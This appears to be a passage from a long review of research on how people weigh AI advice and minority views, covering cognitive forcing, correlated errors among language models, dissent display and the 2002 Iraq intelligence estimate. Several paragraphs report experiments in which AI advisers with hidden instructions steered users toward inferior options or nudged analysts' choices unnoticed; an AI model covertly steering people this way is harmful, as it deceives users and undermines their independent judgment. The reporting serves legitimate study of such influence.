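The usual remedy is cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, and the results of the timed alien puzzles also suggest that it does. In a 2026 review, W. Michael Brode recommends that doctors form an assessment before consulting AI, and that developers build the opportunity to do so into their software.

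*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) gives reason to doubt that this is enough. In this trial, 18 final-year medical students and 30 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first. The other half gave their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise. Participants had no time limit and could replay each recording as often as they liked.

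Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The two groups did not differ overall, but in the last block the people who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI first. The AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers, so the people who had answered first agreed with it on nearly half the recordings.

In this trial, answering first didn't give the protection that the researchers had predicted, but the results don't establish that it makes people worse. Each group had 24 members whose scores varied widely, and the published averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points for the difference in the last block. The pattern across all four blocks did differ significantly between the groups (*p* = 0.037). However, the last block also had mismatched sound and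 pictures, an extra warning sign that may have affected the groups differently.

Participants' first answers did not become less accurate as the AI deteriorated. In the last three blocks, the answers people gave before seeing the AI's output were better on average than their final answers. Schlicker and colleagues found that people lost confidence in their own judgement faster than they lost trust in the AI. When asked an open question after the experiment, only 12.5% said they had noticed the AI becoming less reliable.

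One likely reason for the difference from the alien puzzles is that disagreements were easier to settle in the puzzles. The rules were on the screen, and people could easily check the AI's reason. A doctor who hears a normal heartbeat when the AI reports "abnormal" can replay the recording, but may still have only their own uncertain judgment to weigh against the AI's reported accuracy of 96%. A person's first answer is more useful when they have another way to find out who is right.

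Making a judgement first also failed to protect people from an adviser trying to mislead them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated options in everyday financial and emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI. Some of the AIs had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These AIs shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones, and most people still called them helpful.

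### When people follow the AI and when they keep their own view

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports striking evidence of deference from a trial by the AI company Anthropic. In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to estimate the benefit of an advisory programme for farmers and recommend expanding or ending it. Along the way they made four choices on which experts could reasonably differ. One was whether to measure the crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

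In the study reported in KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a coin flip decided which of two options the agent would favour for each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. The analysts chose the favoured option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Switching the agent's preference from one option to the other therefore raised the chance that an analyst chose the second option from 14% to 86%.

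Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent argued for the other side than when it agreed with them. This is further evidence that stating an opinion first does little to protect against the agent's influence. However, the analysts chose whether to take a side early, and those who did may differ from the rest.

Afterwards, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. The agent's direct argument for expanding or ending the programme had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.069). But knowing which way the agent leaned on the four earlier choices was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations, compared with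 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who examined only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

The analysts were not necessarily wrong to follow the agent, because both options were defensible. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the AI and 55% of those done without it, with median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. But many teams using the same model could make the same debatable choices and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. The trial was small, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started.

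Experience did not reliably protect the analysts, which seems to conflict with *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026). In that study, 20 professionals took a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to break up the task and check the agent's output. The two findings are compatible if expertise mainly helps people catch mistakes, since in the Anthropic trial there was usually no mistake to catch.

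The pathology staff show the opposite pattern. Rosbach and colleagues describe them as largely unwilling to adopt AI estimates that contradicted their own earlier judgement, whether the AI was right or wrong. In 67 of 560 estimates (12%), they moved across the 25% threshold to the AI's side. They must have given way in a larger share of actual disagreements, because the 560 include cases where they and the AI agreed from the start.

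These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate a cause, but people seem most likely to defer when the question has no checkable answer, when the AI offers arguments in conversation, or when they doubt their own skill and have heard that the system is very accurate. They seem more likely to keep their own view when the task is familiar and the AI gives only a number, or when they have little time to reconsider. Overriding good advice also leads to worse decisions. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians answered first and then saw the AI's response, after which their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

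### Choosing an order for the time available

When there is less than a minute to decide, the evidence favours showing the AI's answer first if the AI is known to be more accurate than a hurried person working alone. In the alien puzzles, the AI averaged 0.70 and unaided people with a timer averaged 0.51, so holding back the AI's answer would have protected first answers of limited value. The case for showing the AI first is weaker when the person has already examined the patient and can record an impression in a second or two. If two people are present, one can assess the case without looking at the screen while the other reads the AI's answer, which gives the team a separate human assessment with little delay.

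An AI-first rule depends on the system staying as accurate as it was in testing. Since most participants in the heart-sound trial didn't notice a complete breakdown, a hospital can't rely on the person at the bedside to notice one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers monitor performance across many cases, because they are better able to notice a change than a doctor under time pressure.

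When there are several minutes to decide, the better default is for the decider and the AI to answer without seeing each other's assessments, because this shows the decider any real disagreement while there is still time to check it. This recommendation doesn't rest on experimental evidence of better final answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85% and those who answered first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance, while physicians without AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 16). But the trial did not test blind answers, because in the group that answered first, the AI had read the physicians' answers, which may have made it less useful.

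The extra time in that trial was modest. Cases took an average of 631 seconds with the AI first and 688 seconds with the physician first, or 723 seconds after the researchers excluded physicians who had not followed the instructions. A 57-second delay would hardly matter for most sepsis patients who are not in shock, but before a thrombectomy the patient would lose about five days of healthy life.

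Most evidence on the order of assessments under a short deadline still comes from the alien puzzles. The heart-sound trial set no time limit, and the physicians in Everett and colleagues' trial had an hour for up to six cases and were told to put quality before quantity. That trial also used a version of GPT-4, which is now an old model. A stronger AI makes it more attractive to show the AI's assessment first when time is very short, but it also makes the AI's rare errors harder for a hurried person to notice.

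For work that takes an hour or more, the analyst should write down a view on each important choice before the agent argues for one. A single blind answer at the end comes too late, because the agent may already have made the choices that determine it. IT之家 reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest having the agent ask for the user's view first, or present the strongest case for both sides. The 53-point effect on analysts who had already taken a side suggests that asking first will not be enough. If the choice matters and there is time, a colleague who has not seen the agent's arguments can make it separately.

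## Judge how much weight a minority view deserves

Counting votes is the quickest way to settle a conflict between separate answers, but it assumes that every adviser is equally accurate and that every answer is independent evidence. If the decider knows that either assumption is wrong, it is better to weigh the answers.

### Weights for independent advisers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely before anyone gives an opinion. If an adviser is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is true, their likelihood ratio is *p*/(1 − *p*). As in Wald's test, the decider multiplies the odds in favour of A by this ratio if the adviser says A, and divides by it if the adviser says B. If the advisers err independently, the decider can repeat this for each of them. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each adviser has a weight of ln(*p*/(1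 − *p*)), known as the log-odds, and the side with the larger total is more likely to be right.

An adviser who is right 90% of the time has a factor of 9 and a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time has a factor of 1.5 and a weight of 0.41. If one 90% adviser says A and two 60% advisers say B, the odds in favour of A are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so the lone adviser is right with probability 0.80. It would take six independent 60% advisers to outweigh the 90% adviser.

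If the two opponents are copies of each other, the second adds no information, so the odds that the lone view is right become 9/1.5 = 6, a probability of 0.86. Copying matters more when all three advisers are equally accurate. If each is right 70% of the time, as in the earlier examples, the minority's chance of being right rises from 30% to 50% when the two in the majority are copies.

If the lone adviser's answer is true in only one such case in ten, the starting odds are 1/9 instead of 1, and the probability falls from 0.80 to 0.31. Many advisers are also more reliable when they give one answer than when they give the other. Suppose an alert sounds for 90% of patients who are bleeding internally and 30% of those who are not. An alarm multiplies the odds of a bleed by 3, while silence divides them by 7, so silence deserves more weight.

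### What records a weight needs

To calculate such weights, a hospital needs records of similar past cases showing what each adviser answered before seeing anyone else's answer, and what turned out to be true. A few cases are not enough, because an adviser who has been right 9 times out of 10 could have a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 99.7% (95% interval). Even if the two opponents are each known to be right exactly 60% of the time, the chance that the lone view is right could then be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%. After 90 correct answers out of 100, that range narrows to between about 67% and 90%.

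The records should also show which advisers fail on the same cases. The most direct evidence is a count of how often this adviser was right in past disagreements of the same kind between these two. Using that count doesn't require assuming that the advisers' errors are independent, but such disagreements may be rare. Missing outcomes can also bias the count, for example if nobody learns what happened to the patients sent home.

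When advisers have no track records, giving them equal weight is a reasonable start, as long as those that share a model, a sensor or a source count as one. Test results on similar cases are better than nothing.

### How far language models share their errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection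 between the two. A decider therefore can't tell from the companies' names which models are likely to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026) converted such correlations into a number of independent votes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. If the errors of *k* advisers have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ). Nine models from seven developers judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models like them could not raise that above 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

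Weighting the models by accuracy raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%. A statistical method that estimates each adviser's accuracy from the pattern of agreement alone lowered it to 70.7%, probably because it counted shared errors as evidence of skill. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. By the same measure, ten human annotators were worth roughly four to six votes, though that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

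Newer models also fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, compared with the 2.3% predicted from correlations between pairs of models. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests a limit on any weighting scheme, because weighting can't select a correct answer that no adviser has given.

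Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that if two advisers accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a correlation of ρ between those errors, they both accept the same false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and about 2.5% of the time if the correlation is 0.3. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect, from the internal activity of 15 models, whether each model took a claim to be true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different developers rather than the same developer reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only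 from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose slightly. Each model's accuracy mattered, as well as the difference between the models.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no records. Software prompts each model with a claim and its opposite, such as "the dose is above the limit" and "the dose is not above the limit". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In tests on the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors. It misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

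### Three models and 686 splits

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a language model outvoted by two others is right, and whether software can detect when it is. The researchers put 1,754 questions from six standard tests to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could change its own in each of two further rounds. After the second of these rounds, the models were still split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone model was right on 175 of them (25.5%). That rate ranged from 14% on questions about what a pronoun refers to, to 47% on common-sense questions.

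The pronoun questions have only two possible answers, so the published totals also show how reliable agreement was. After debate, the three models were right on about 84% of the questions where they all agreed, and the majority was right on 86% of those where they stayed split, so unanimity was not a sign of greater accuracy.

He and colleagues then trained a classifier, a small decision-tree program, to decide when to overturn the majority. It reads 22 features of each debate:

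- Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the lone model kept its position, whether it introduced new arguments, and how often other models endorsed each side's reasoning.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at the start.
- Eight come from GPT-4o, which grades the reasoning without being told the right answer and notes, for example, whether a model switched sides without a real reason.

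The classifier relied most on the endorsements. If the lone model's reasoning received nearly as many as the majority's, the majority was less reliable. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, a precision of 81.2%. This raised overall accuracy by 1.7 percentage points but recovered only 22% of the cases in which the lone model was right. It did best on arithmetic, where a lone model can often identify a specific mistake and all 11 reversals were correct.

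These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because He and colleagues tuned the threshold for overturning a vote separately on each test, using the same predictions they then scored. With a single threshold for all six tests, the best gain was 1.1 points. The precision is based on only 48 reversals, so its 95% interval is wide, from about 68% to 90%. All three models are now old, so the 25.5% may not apply to a team's own advisers.

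For comparison, GPT-4o read each full debate and chose the answer itself. It overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that GPT-4o shares with the debating models. That may be part of the reason, but GPT-4o also overturned more than three times as many majorities as the classifier, which acted only when its estimated probability was high. GPT-4o was still somewhat able to spot a correct minority, since 43% of its reversals were right, compared with 25.5% if it had reversed every split.

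### When a minority that is probably wrong is worth following

Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, but one often does more harm than the other. Let *q* be the probability that the minority is right, *M* the harm from missing a right minority, and *R* the harm from wrongly reversing a right majority. The expected harm is *qM* from following the majority and (1 − *q*)*R* from following the minority, so following the minority is better when *M*/*R* is greater than (1 − *q*)/*q*. If *q* is 25.5%, missing a right minority must do more than about 2.9 times as much harm as a wrong reversal.

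This assumes that one of the two answers is right. He and colleagues counted the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong, but both can be wrong when a question has several possible answers. Replacing one wrong answer with another may do no harm, in which case the true ratio would be lower.

| Policy | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Pays if a missed minority costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
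| Always follow the minority | 175 | 511 | 2.9 times a wrong reversal |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 1.3 times |
| Trained classifier | 39 | 9 | 0.2 times |

The table compares each policy with leaving the vote alone. The best policy also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a correct minority is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as wrongly reversing the majority, the judge is better than the classifier because it reverses more votes, unless someone retunes the classifier to act more often. If it is more than about four times as harmful, following the minority in every split is better than using the judge.

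The weight a minority view deserves also depends on what it recommends. The triage nurse should bring her patient forward if the chance of a heart attack is above about 5%. A lone adviser who recommends this against two others therefore needs only about a 5% chance of being right, while one who recommends leaving him in the queue needs about a 95% chance.

### Asking advisers to predict the vote

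*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) presents a way to identify some cases when a minority is right, without records of accuracy. Each person answers a question and also predicts how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

Their example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it as a large, historic city, and they expect almost everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that Harrisburg is the capital and expect to be in the minority. The average prediction for the share of "no" answers is therefore very low. The actual share is higher than predicted, so the method selects "no", which is correct. Weighting votes by confidence failed here because both sides were about equally confident.

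The method made 21% fewer errors than majority voting across 490 questions, including some where dermatologists judged whether skin lesions were benign or malignant. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. If the available evidence is misleading, the method may select a wrong answer that fits it.

Gains have been smaller for forecasts. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) tested the method on sports results and US elections. Among people who had scored well on a test of political knowledge, the method predicted 82.7% of election races correctly, compared with 79.6% for a majority vote. Among people who had rated themselves extremely knowledgeable, it was right in 71.8% of races, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. For football games, it did slightly worse than a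 majority vote in the full sample and slightly better among people who had scored well on a quiz.

The surprisingly popular method suits a large panel much better than a team of three. If two of three advisers give the same answer and both expect unanimous agreement, the average predicted support for their answer is at least two-thirds, and its actual support is two-thirds. If the lone dissenter expects any support for the majority answer, that answer gets less support than predicted, so the dissenter's answer is always surprisingly popular, whether or not it is right.

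### Overrides that improved lending

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied real disagreements between people and an algorithm through a field experiment at a lender. Evaluators assessed loan applications with the algorithm's help. They had either limited or rich information, and either saw the algorithm's rationale or did not. In all four conditions, people and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone.

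The benefit came from a small number of overrides. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, co-author Tian Lu explains that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that too much disagreement made decisions worse. Overrides helped mainly when the factors behind a recommendation contradicted each other or didn't fit the case. Showing evaluators the rationale hardly changed how often they disagreed, but it made their overrides more accurate. The lender rejected fewer good borrowers without a significant rise in bad loans.

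Wang and colleagues also found that differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions led to more disagreement but not better results. An adviser who thinks differently will often dissent, so dissent alone isn't enough reason to believe them. The experiment concerned loans, so it can't show whether people would notice such contradictions in a few seconds.

### Signs a decider can look for quickly

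Someone with ten seconds to decide can ask the lone adviser for a fact the others didn't have, but can't calculate weights. The triage nurse has seen that her patient is grey and sweating, and if the software scored only his pulse and temperature, her view adds evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information did. In small-business lending, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they gathered and used more information that is hard to put into numbers.

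A fact that someone can check on the spot is safer to act on than a new argument about facts everyone already has. In six of the classifier's nine wrong reversals, the majority was plainly right, but the lone model had argued much as correct minorities do, for example by holding its position or adding arguments that looked independent.

Expertise should count when it concerns this kind of case and someone has tested it. Seniority in another field doesn't qualify, and the election forecasts show that a person's rating of their own expertise can be a poor measure of it.

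The decider should also find out where each opinion came from. Two dissenters who consulted the same chatbot should count as one opinion, just as the colleague who only repeated the software's score added no new one. People rarely adjust for this without prompting. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people gave an algorithm's advice roughly the same weight whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. Telling them which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, and a triage screen could list those inputs beside the score.

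If a lone adviser has no new fact, no tested expertise and no separate source, it is usually better to follow the majority, unless a missed warning would do far more harm than a false alarm. An experienced receptionist who can say only that the man "looks wrong" may still have a more than 5% chance of being right, which is enough to justify bringing him forward.

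## Show the minority view to the person deciding

The person deciding can weigh a minority view only if they see it. Such views are often lost before that, usually by accident, when a program or a colleague combines several answers into one.

### How dissent disappears on the way

Averaging can hide a minority view. Suppose three advisers estimate the chance that the triage nurse's patient is having a heart attack. The average is 4% if all three say 4%, but also if two say 1% and the third says 10%. Either way, it is below the 5% at which she should bring him forward. But in the second case, one adviser may have noticed something the others missed, and she could find out in seconds by asking. Averaging actions can be worse. If one doctor recommends a full dose of a clot-dissolving drug and another recommends none because of suspected bleeding, half a dose is wrong whichever doctor is right.

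A single confidence score has a similar effect. A score of 67% could mean that three models each gave the answer a 67% probability, or that two gave it 100% and the third gave it 0%. In the second case, there is a specific conflict to look into.

A ranked list that shows only the top few options can hide a minority view. Suppose three advisers each list five diagnoses for a woman with chest pain, and software gives five points for a first place, four for a second, and so on. One adviser's first choice is a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, which the other two leave out. The tear gets five points, while a diagnosis that all three rank third gets nine. A screen that shows only the top three diagnoses will probably omit the tear, even though giving blood thinners for a suspected heart attack could kill a patient who has one.

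Written summaries are harder to check because a smooth summary doesn't show what it left out. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes an "opinion smoothing problem", in which software merges varied opinions into a single sentiment. It also warns that models summarising conflicting scientific evidence may describe a consensus that does not exist.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured how well AI summaries represent minority opinions. Researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US on each of two questions, and asked them whether they thought their view differed from most people's. Eighteen language models then summarised the opinions, and a program trained on human ratings scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions from people who thought they were in the minority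 scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariff policy and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. When software identified unusual opinions instead, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. Groups chosen at random differed by 0.001 to 0.002.

These gaps are small, and the scoring program agreed only moderately with human raters. Summarising a thousand opinions is also very different from summarising five. But people who thought they were in the minority often wrote hesitantly, which may have made their views easier to leave out. A junior doctor who disagrees with a consultant may be hesitant too.

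### Simulated groups agree too readily

Dissent may never appear if a planner asks language models to simulate a discussion instead of holding one. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, compared simulated groups with 100 real ones. The real groups had discussed the Wason task, a puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right answer is to turn over the cards showing the vowel and the odd number.

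Shao created one AI agent for each participant, gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion, and let the agents talk. All the agents ran on one DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, while the agents almost always spoke, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person spoke. Among these, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode. Shao adopted this comparison after seeing the results, but the gaps were even larger in the comparison planned in advance, which used all 100 groups.

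Agreement was also a poor sign of being right. Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" so that the agents could not recall the well-known answer. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of the groups still agreed, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer.

The result comes from a single puzzle, and the error may go the other way on questions of opinion. In a small trial with 20 people in five groups, based on a classroom discussion of AI in hiring, the agents changed their assigned opinions less than the people did. A planner therefore shouldn't use a simulated discussion to estimate how much real advisers will disagree. When AI agents discuss a case, giving the person deciding their first answers beside their final ones would show how much disagreement the discussion removed.

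### One, three or five AI advisers

People may also misjudge a panel when they can see all of its answers. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person judged 50 short profiles on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. They gave an initial answer, read the AI advice with a short explanation, and then gave a final answer.

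In the main experiment, 260 people had one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, and each was right on 35 of the 50 profiles, or 70%. Before seeing any advice, people were right about 64% of the time. On the income task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the figures were 68% and 64%. The two groups did not reliably differ on reoffending. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. One reason may be that the advisers had all learned from the same 500 cases and so probably shared many errors.

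Tsuchiya and Baba also examined what people did when the panel agreed and when it split. The table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when most of the panel was wrong.

| AI panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, all agree | 21% | 42% | 32% |
| Three, split 2–1 | 60% | 75% | 65% |
| Five, all agree | 20% | 58% | 44% |
| Five, split 4–1 | 51% | 50% | 62% |
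| Five, split 3–2 | 68% | 84% | 67% |

With three advisers, a single dissent made people roughly two to three times as likely to keep a right answer. The evidence is weaker for panels of five. The only significant difference there was between unanimous and 3–2 panels on income, and the figures rest on few cases per person because unanimous panels of five were seldom wrong.

A dissent also made people more likely to reject good advice. On the income task, people who started with a wrong answer switched to the correct one 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, but only 46% of the time when one adviser dissented. The dissent seems to have made people more cautious about the majority without making them better at recognising when it was wrong.

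When panels split 2–1 or 4–1, people were still more accurate after the advice than before it on all three tasks. When panels split 3–2, accuracy did not improve significantly on any task, and confidence fell on two. In a further experiment with 88 people, giving three advisers faces, names and a conversational tone did not significantly change accuracy.

Participants in the study had no tight deadline. A session took about 50 minutes, or roughly a minute per case, and they had to identify which features each adviser had relied on before continuing. Someone with ten seconds to decide might overlook a lone dissent.

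Advisers also tend to disagree on harder cases, where their advice is worse, so it is hard to isolate the effect of showing the disagreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in an experiment in which 240 people assessed used-car prices. An AI system combined one assessment based on photographs of the car with another based on its specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed.

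Showing people that the assessments agreed made them follow the advice more, although agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. Their decisions did not change when they were shown that the assessments disagreed, perhaps because they assumed the system had already resolved the conflict when it gave its combined advice. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants, by contrast, had to choose between separate advisers.

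Simply showing that assessments disagree may therefore not be enough. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, stating what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself rather than each side's full case.

### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

In September 2002, while the US was debating military action against Iraq, several senators asked the intelligence agencies for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, of Iraq's weapons programmes. Such estimates normally took months, but the agencies finished this one in three weeks. In October they also released a public white paper. Officials had adapted its main judgements from the classified estimate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the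 two versions.

One dispute concerned aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. According to the classified text, most agencies saw the tubes as strong evidence of a nuclear weapons programme, but the Department of Energy thought they probably had nothing to do with it. The white paper attributed the dissent only to "some" specialists, so readers could not tell that it came from the government's own nuclear experts.

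Even the phrase "most agencies" in the classified text was misleading. Four of the agencies analysed intelligence from all sources, and they were evenly split. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the tubes were for nuclear weapons, while the Department of Energy and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not. The drafters got a majority only by also counting two agencies whose main job was to collect intelligence.

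Air Force intelligence, which had the main responsibility for technical analysis of drones, also dissented. It argued in a footnote that Iraq's new drone was so small that its main role was probably reconnaissance. The white paper omitted the footnote and stated that most analysts believed the drone was probably for delivering biological weapons. Officials also turned assessments into statements of fact by deleting phrases such as "we judge", and they removed an admission that they had little specific information about Iraq's chemical stockpile.

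The officials gave mundane reasons. The one responsible for the white paper told the Committee that he had avoided "we" as a matter of style, because he didn't know whose name the paper would carry. Others said they had left out disagreements between agencies so that Iraq would not learn which cover stories sounded plausible. The paper could have kept the doubt, even though secrecy might justify withholding an agency's name. A 1998 white paper had almost never used "we" but still expressed uncertainty with words such as "probably".

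The Committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the agencies' judgements to the public, and that leaving out the dissenters' names gave readers an incomplete picture of the debate. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

Haste probably kept at least one dissent out of the classified estimate. An analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the judgement about drones but did not join the Air Force's footnote. He called this "probably an example of the speed of the process". A colleague said that the key judgements at the front did not properly reflect the detail at the back, and that many readers never get past the front. But many analysts said that more time would not have changed their main conclusions, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that haste had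 not caused the estimate's fundamental flaws. Displaying dissent more clearly would have shown readers how divided the agencies were, but it could not have corrected the majority's analysis.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US agencies, now regulates such reports through Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). Under the directive, analysts should fully consider significant differences between agencies and bring them to the reader's attention. They should also acknowledge important contrary information and assess plausible alternatives, above all those that are unlikely but would have serious effects. Where appropriate, they should name signs that would change their judgement.

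The directive also separates likelihood from confidence, which a single confidence score can blur. Likelihood is the chance that something will happen, and each term for it has a fixed range. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%. Confidence describes how good the basis for the judgement is. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence.

ODNI requires a clear main message at the front but doesn't specify where a dissent must appear or how long it may be. A footnote on page 40 could arguably comply, but a hurried reader would probably not reach it.

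### A dissent line that takes ten seconds to read

At about four words a second, a person can read 40 words in ten seconds. This is enough for a dissent line with four parts:

- the claim, and who is making it;
- the strongest evidence for it, preferably a fact that the other advisers did not have;
- the consequence if it is right;
- the fastest check, and how long it takes.

For the woman with chest pain, the line could read:

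> The junior doctor thinks the patient may have an aortic tear because her blood pressure is 40 points lower in her left arm. If so, blood thinners could kill her. The fastest check is a CT scan, which takes 10 minutes.

These 27 words give the doctor the inputs to the break-even rule. The evidence helps the doctor judge how likely the claim is, the consequence shows how much harm ignoring it could do, and the check shows how long it would take to find out. Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 10% chance of a tear, and treating the patient for a heart attack would do 100 units of harm if she has a tear. Ignoring the dissent then has an expected harm of 10 units. If each minute of delay does 0.3 units of harm, waiting ten minutes for a scan that would settle the question does only 3. If no check fits the time budget, the line should include that fact, because the doctor may still be able to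 choose a treatment that is safe whichever diagnosis is right.

The Air Force's footnote was about 50 words long and contained a claim, a source and a piece of evidence. It lacked a consequence and a check, but its main problem was that officials could delete it without changing the sentence it contradicted. A dissent line should therefore sit directly below the recommendation, and anyone who shortens or forwards the recommendation should have to include the dissent. If three people pass on a report in turn and each has an 80% chance of keeping the dissent, it reaches the person deciding about half the time.

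The dissenter should write the line, or at least approve it. If the software that produced the majority recommendation also summarizes the objection, it may understate it.

### A flag, a line or a cluttered screen

A simpler design is an attention flag, which marks a decision as disputed without explaining why. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared flags with full recommendations in an experiment with about 300 chess players, including 36 with master titles. Software showed players the best move at critical moments in some games, only flagged those moments as important in others, and gave no help in the rest.

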